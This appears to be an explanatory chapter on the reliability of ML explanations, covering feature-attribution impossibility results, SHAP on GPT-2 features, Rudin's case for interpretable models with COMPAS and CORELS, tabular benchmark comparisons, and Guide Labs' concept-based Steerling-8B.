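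Choosing which factors to report is harder when they interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives the two largest factors lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

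Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the notice would mention neither. In this case, the explanation's purpose rules out some measures but still leaves more than one to choose from.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't tell you about nearby inputs

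Some uses of explanations are precise enough to test mathematically. A rejected applicant may ask whether raising a particular feature would help, a question researchers call recourse. A hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about how the output changes near the current input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods can't answer them reliably.

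The family consists of methods that meet two conditions:

- Completeness, extended to baselines made up of many inputs: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline (for SHAP, the training data).
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then feature j gets the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

Integrated gradients meets both, given some smoothness. So does the more common version of SHAP, the one that ignores correlations in the data.

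The main theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around x, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

The theorem applies to any rule that guesses between any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. If p is the rule's lowest chance of being right over all the models that rise, and q is its lowest chance over all those that fall, then p + q ≤ 1, a limit that a coin toss already reaches with p = q = ½.

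Integrated gradients can give a feature zero attribution even when the output is sensitive to it. Suppose a model with one feature computes f(t) = 4t(1 − t), and we explain its output at t = 1 from the baseline 0. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0) = 0, the same as for a constant model. But the slope at t = 1 is −4, so a small increase in t lowers the output sharply. The attribution doesn't reflect this because the curve rises on the first half of the path and falls by the same amount on the second.

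The attribution could also be positive. If we redraw the curve far from t = 1 so that f(0) = −5, the attribution becomes 5, but the slope at t = 1 is still −4. The general proof likewise keeps the model unchanged near x and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. Linearity extends the argument to many features.

The zero in this example is correct in that the output at t = 1 is the same as at the baseline, but it does not mean that changing t would make no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this mistake by treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival estimates.

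The attribution and the slope can also have opposite signs in simple models, not only in ones built for the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline that averages zero and has a variance between ½ and 1, the signs are opposite at least 28% of the time.

They then tested real networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained 10 networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked how well the attribution predicted either the direction of the output's change or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data,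 but every method was near chance on images.

These experiments are a fair test of common practice, but they understate how much information the attributions contain. In the recourse test, a positive attribution is taken to mean "increase this feature". That can be wrong even for a linear model, where the attribution is w(x − b), which has the opposite sign to w whenever the input x is below the baseline b. If the baseline is the average input, this happens about half the time. Someone who knows x and b could still recover w exactly by dividing the attribution by x − b. The sign change may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since x − b is then never negative. The image tests used single pixels, so they don't show whether a map finds the right region.

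The theorems don't cover every case. They don't apply to linear models, which are too simple. For small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still fail because they also depend on the distant baseline. Extra assumptions about the data or training could also help if they ruled out the problematic models. Limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough by itself.

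### Asking the model directly

To find out whether a feature matters near x, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of changing it many times and looking at the output. They give a formula for the number of trials needed. Suppose the output can't change faster than the inputs, and we want to detect a 1% change in output when the features move by up to 5%. With one feature, five random trials detect such a change about 90% of the time. With 10 features changing together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials, and with 20, about 200 million.

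Altering inputs works well when an auditor has a specific question about one or a few features, but poorly for searching a whole image for whatever matters. The altered inputs must also be ones the auditor cares about, as small changes to a loan application usually are.

### SHAP on a language model's internal features

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed applied the same idea inside a language model in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it read sentences from film reviews. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's influence on the classifier. Then they raised the values of 116 features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted GPT-2's preference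 for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of these effects. Their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with size is also fragile, since none of the correlations in repeated samples of 20 features remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

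SHAP may not be the only cause of this result, for two reasons. First, SHAP explained the classifier, while the intervention measured GPT-2, so even a perfect explanation of the classifier could have failed. Second, the scores were averaged over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, a feature's average score equals its weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in the background sample. Both samples came from the same collection, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is close to random. The classifier's weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. SHAP scores for individual sentences also avoid it, but in a separate test that switched features off, their correlation with direction was only 0.14 among active features.

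Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared the attribution methods with one another, using a small neural network in place of the linear classifier. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, far higher than with the measured effects, so their agreement was little evidence that they were right. Disagreement may be more informative. When Kamp and colleagues trained language models on random labels, so that no word or position deserved special importance, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased.

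## Should interpretable models replace explained black boxes, and would accuracy suffer?

One way to avoid unreliable post-hoc explanations is to use inherently interpretable models, in which the explanation people read is part of the model's own computation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published version 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models. She uses "black box" both for models too complicated for people to follow and for models that their owners keep secret.

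### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behavior. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use the readable model instead. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can trust neither it nor the black box.

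The argument works for a second model, though the 10% disagreement is less alarming because anyone who has both outputs for a case can see whether they agree. If a bank refused a loan and the second model predicts approval, the applicant can ignore the explanation. It is harder to notice when the second model gives the same output as the first for a different reason, and this can happen even if their outputs always agree.

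Some explanations are much narrower. For example, "With $5,000 less debt, the bank would have approved this loan" applies only to one applicant. Running the model once can confirm that it is exactly true, though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Rudin's argument shows only that such an explanation is incomplete. She partly accepts this, since she would be happy to call many explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

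She also objects to explanations that are faithful but incomplete. A loan applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to pay off $5,000, and the lender doesn't know which is easier. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not what it does with them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same. These objections are about usefulness, so their strength depends on what someone wants to know.

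### The race-based explanation of COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A straight line fits a curved relationship with age badly, and including race can correct part of the error because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. Race could therefore improve the linear model's fit even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin claims only that this is possible, and it would not show that COMPAS is fair, since a score can disadvantage a group through features correlated with race.

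Outsiders couldn't settle the matter by reading the COMPAS formula, because it is a trade secret. According to Rudin, the documentation indicates that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. For COMPAS, then, disclosure would solve the problem without a new model.

Her practical objections to COMPAS don't depend on faithfulness. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know this. It also needs more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of questionnaires with three entries.

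### Two proposed rules

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. She also offers a weaker rule, which would require organizations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. She warns that the stronger rule could keep companies out of useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

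The stronger rule takes effect only once someone has found the interpretable model, and a company selling a black box has little reason to look for one. The search can also be difficult. Rudin acknowledges that finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard and that many organizations lack analysts with the right training. The weaker rule at least makes the seller try to build an interpretable model, and she expects fear of public criticism to make that effort serious. How often the stronger rule would apply depends on how much less accurate interpretable models are.

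### Rudin's evidence on accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her main example is a model from CORELS, an algorithm that learns short lists of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS. Its use of sex is open to challenge, but a defendant can see that the model uses it.

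CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The algorithm uses theorems to discard large groups of rule lists without trying them, and it found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

This is weaker evidence against complex machine learning than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It shows that a secret score with more than 130 factors had no advantage over three public rules. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted recidivism about equally well. But recidivism may simply be hard to predict, leaving a complex model little room to do better.

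In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a challenge that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on this data.

She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy by helping people fix their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model during development, but the team could then have trained a black box on the corrected data.

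For images, Rudin's collaborators add a prototype layer to the end of a neural network, because short rules about pixels would make no sense. During training, this layer selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then measures how similar parts of a new photograph are to each prototype and scores each label with a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from.

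The weighted sum is the model's actual computation, but it can still mislead. The network learns its own measure of similarity, and the explanation doesn't show what that measure responds to. Two patches might match because of the shape of a head, its color or the background. Rudin writes of one example that a prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" to a typical sparrow's head. If the match actually depends on the background, a viewer will wrongly conclude that the model relied on the head.

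### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. If L(f) is a model's error and L* is the lowest error achieved, the set is

{f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

for some small tolerance ε. Real data are limited and noisy, so this set can be large. For example, a model that is right 68% of the time on 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test usually can't separate it from a rival at 67%.

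Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy, which Rudin takes as a sign that many Rashomon sets are large and varied. Such a set probably contains some functions that a simpler function approximates well, and the simpler function is then probably in the set too. She presents this as a reason to expect accurate interpretable models, not as proof that they exist.

An interpretable model can be less accurate than a neural network. Suppose there are ten independent on-off features, each on half the time, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Many neural networks could learn this perfectly, but a list of rules that uses only nine of the features would do no better than chance. The correct rule is still simple enough to state in one sentence, so whether anyone finds an accurate interpretable model may depend on which kinds of model they try.

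A large Rashomon set also limits what people can learn from a faithful explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2022 finding that models with nearly the same accuracy can assign attributions of opposite sign to the same feature. Rudin sees having many such models as an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that makes most sense. But she doesn't claim that the features in the chosen model cause the outcome. Someone who reads the three CORELS rules learns exactly how that model predicts reoffending, but much less about why people reoffend.

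### Larger comparisons on tabular data

Since Rudin wrote, researchers have compared many more models on tables of data, such as medical or loan records. A leading interpretable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). In its basic form, it adds up one curve per feature:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

An explainable boosting machine learns its curves with boosted decision trees, and a reader can plot each curve to get an exact description of the model. But Fang, Tan and colleagues point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) that measuring the uncertainty in the curves has required a lot of computation, so it is hard to know which features matter.

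Sometimes the EBM is almost as accurate as black boxes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared them on detecting heart disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430, while the best black boxes listed, CatBoost and TabICL, scored 0.8439 and 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a shortfall of less than 0.005 as unimportant, and the EBM stayed within that margin against every competitor. It also made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

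Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, conclude from a broader evaluation that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This means that interpretable models are not always less accurate, but they could still be less accurate on average.

There does seem to be an accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including the interpretable EBM, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of d points implies an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). After several versions of each model were tuned and blended, the EBM scored 1292, the tree-based black box LightGBM 1532 and the neural network RealMLP 1569. LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM about 80% of the time, and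 RealMLP should beat it about 83% of the time.

Elo ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. By this measure, the EBM would have lost to CatBoost on the heart disease data too. The EBM also easily beat the default random forest, a black box whose rating Erickson and colleagues fixed at 1000. But a blend of several EBMs is harder to read than one, so the EBM's rating may overstate the performance of the version people would want to use.

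Black boxes have improved since then. The current leaders are neural networks trained in advance and then applied to new tables. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, won 95% of its comparisons with other methods on the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). *Seldon TFM family* (2026) puts the leaders' ratings at roughly 1900 to 2000. Ratings can shift as new models join, so the EBM's 2025 rating isn't strictly comparable, but the gap between it and the leaders has probably grown.

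Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran an even larger study, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. They compared the methods with one another rather than with black boxes, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. The "interpretability tax" they report is extra training time. But their results are relevant to Rudin's weaker rule, because they suggest that a company that reported only one interpretable method could easily miss a better one. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently best at predicting categories.

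The average loss of accuracy is a poor guide to the loss for a particular loan or medical model, which may lose none. This favors Rudin's weaker rule, because it requires a comparison on the task in question. A model that passes may still be hard for the people affected to use. OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from the University of Magdeburg in Germany, objects that a model that is interpretable in principle isn't automatically clear to end users.

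### A language model with concepts built in

Language models are a harder test because their inputs aren't a short list of meaningful features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs in August 2026, describes an attempt to build interpretability into a language model. Its last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 work on randomization tests. Guide Labs builds interpretable models, so it has an interest in showing that they work well.

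Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of it is a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, which turns the text into a list of numbers h at each position. A concept layer then rewrites h as a sum:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a direction for one of 33,732 named concepts, which the model learned from labeled text, and kᵢ is how active the concept is. The Uⱼ are directions for 101,196 further concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. To score a possible word y, the model multiplies h by that word's weights W_y, so the score splits in the same way:

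score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

A score of 6 for "goal" might consist of 3 from "football", 1 from "sports reporting", 1.5 from unlabeled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. At most 32 named and 128 unlabeled concepts contribute at each position.

The sum is exact, but the remainder ε makes up any difference, so it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. The size of ε and the accuracy of the concepts' names matter more. Before instruction tuning, the concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. This figure includes unlabeled concepts, so the share from concepts named in advance is smaller. A language model judge rated how well each named concept's name matches the words it makes more likely, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

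A built-in explanation can also mislead even when its numbers are correct. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The effect shown for the concept would be correct, but the reader wouldn't know that gender contributed to it. Researchers call this concept leakage, and Guide Labs designed parts of the training to reduce it.

Guide Labs promises faithful answers only to specified questions, such as how much a concept added to a word's score. It doesn't claim that people can understand every neuron. The transformer's 32 layers determine which concepts become active, and they remain largely opaque.

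Steerling-8B traces an output back to the input words using integrated gradients, with a "mask" token as the baseline. The model is trained to treat this token as a missing word, which makes it a much better baseline than an arbitrary one. But integrated gradients also averages gradients at points between the mask and the real word, and the training Guide Labs describes includes only masks and real words.

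### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. It reports that the layer caused a small, fixed offset in performance rather than a penalty that grew with compute. In standard models, which predict one word at a time, the lowest achievable loss (a measure of prediction error) fell in proportion to compute^−0.060 without the layer and compute^−0.070 with it.

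Taken literally, these exponents mean that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually catch up. Guide Labs thinks the difference is partly an artifact, because the concept layer hurts the performance of the smallest models. It takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. The experiments are good evidence that the performance gap doesn't grow rapidly in the range tested, but weaker evidence about much larger models.

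Leaving part of the output unexplained also limits the loss of accuracy. When Guide Labs removed the unexplained part, ε, from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%.

Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling-8B with open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The two columns use different sets of tests.

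| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models, which Guide Labs rounds to 10%. It beat the two weakest and trailed the other four by 8 to 16 points. After instruction tuning, it was about 26% below the average. Guide Labs also found that the model's main training data contained too little math and code, so the table doesn't let us tell how much of either gap comes from the concept layer.
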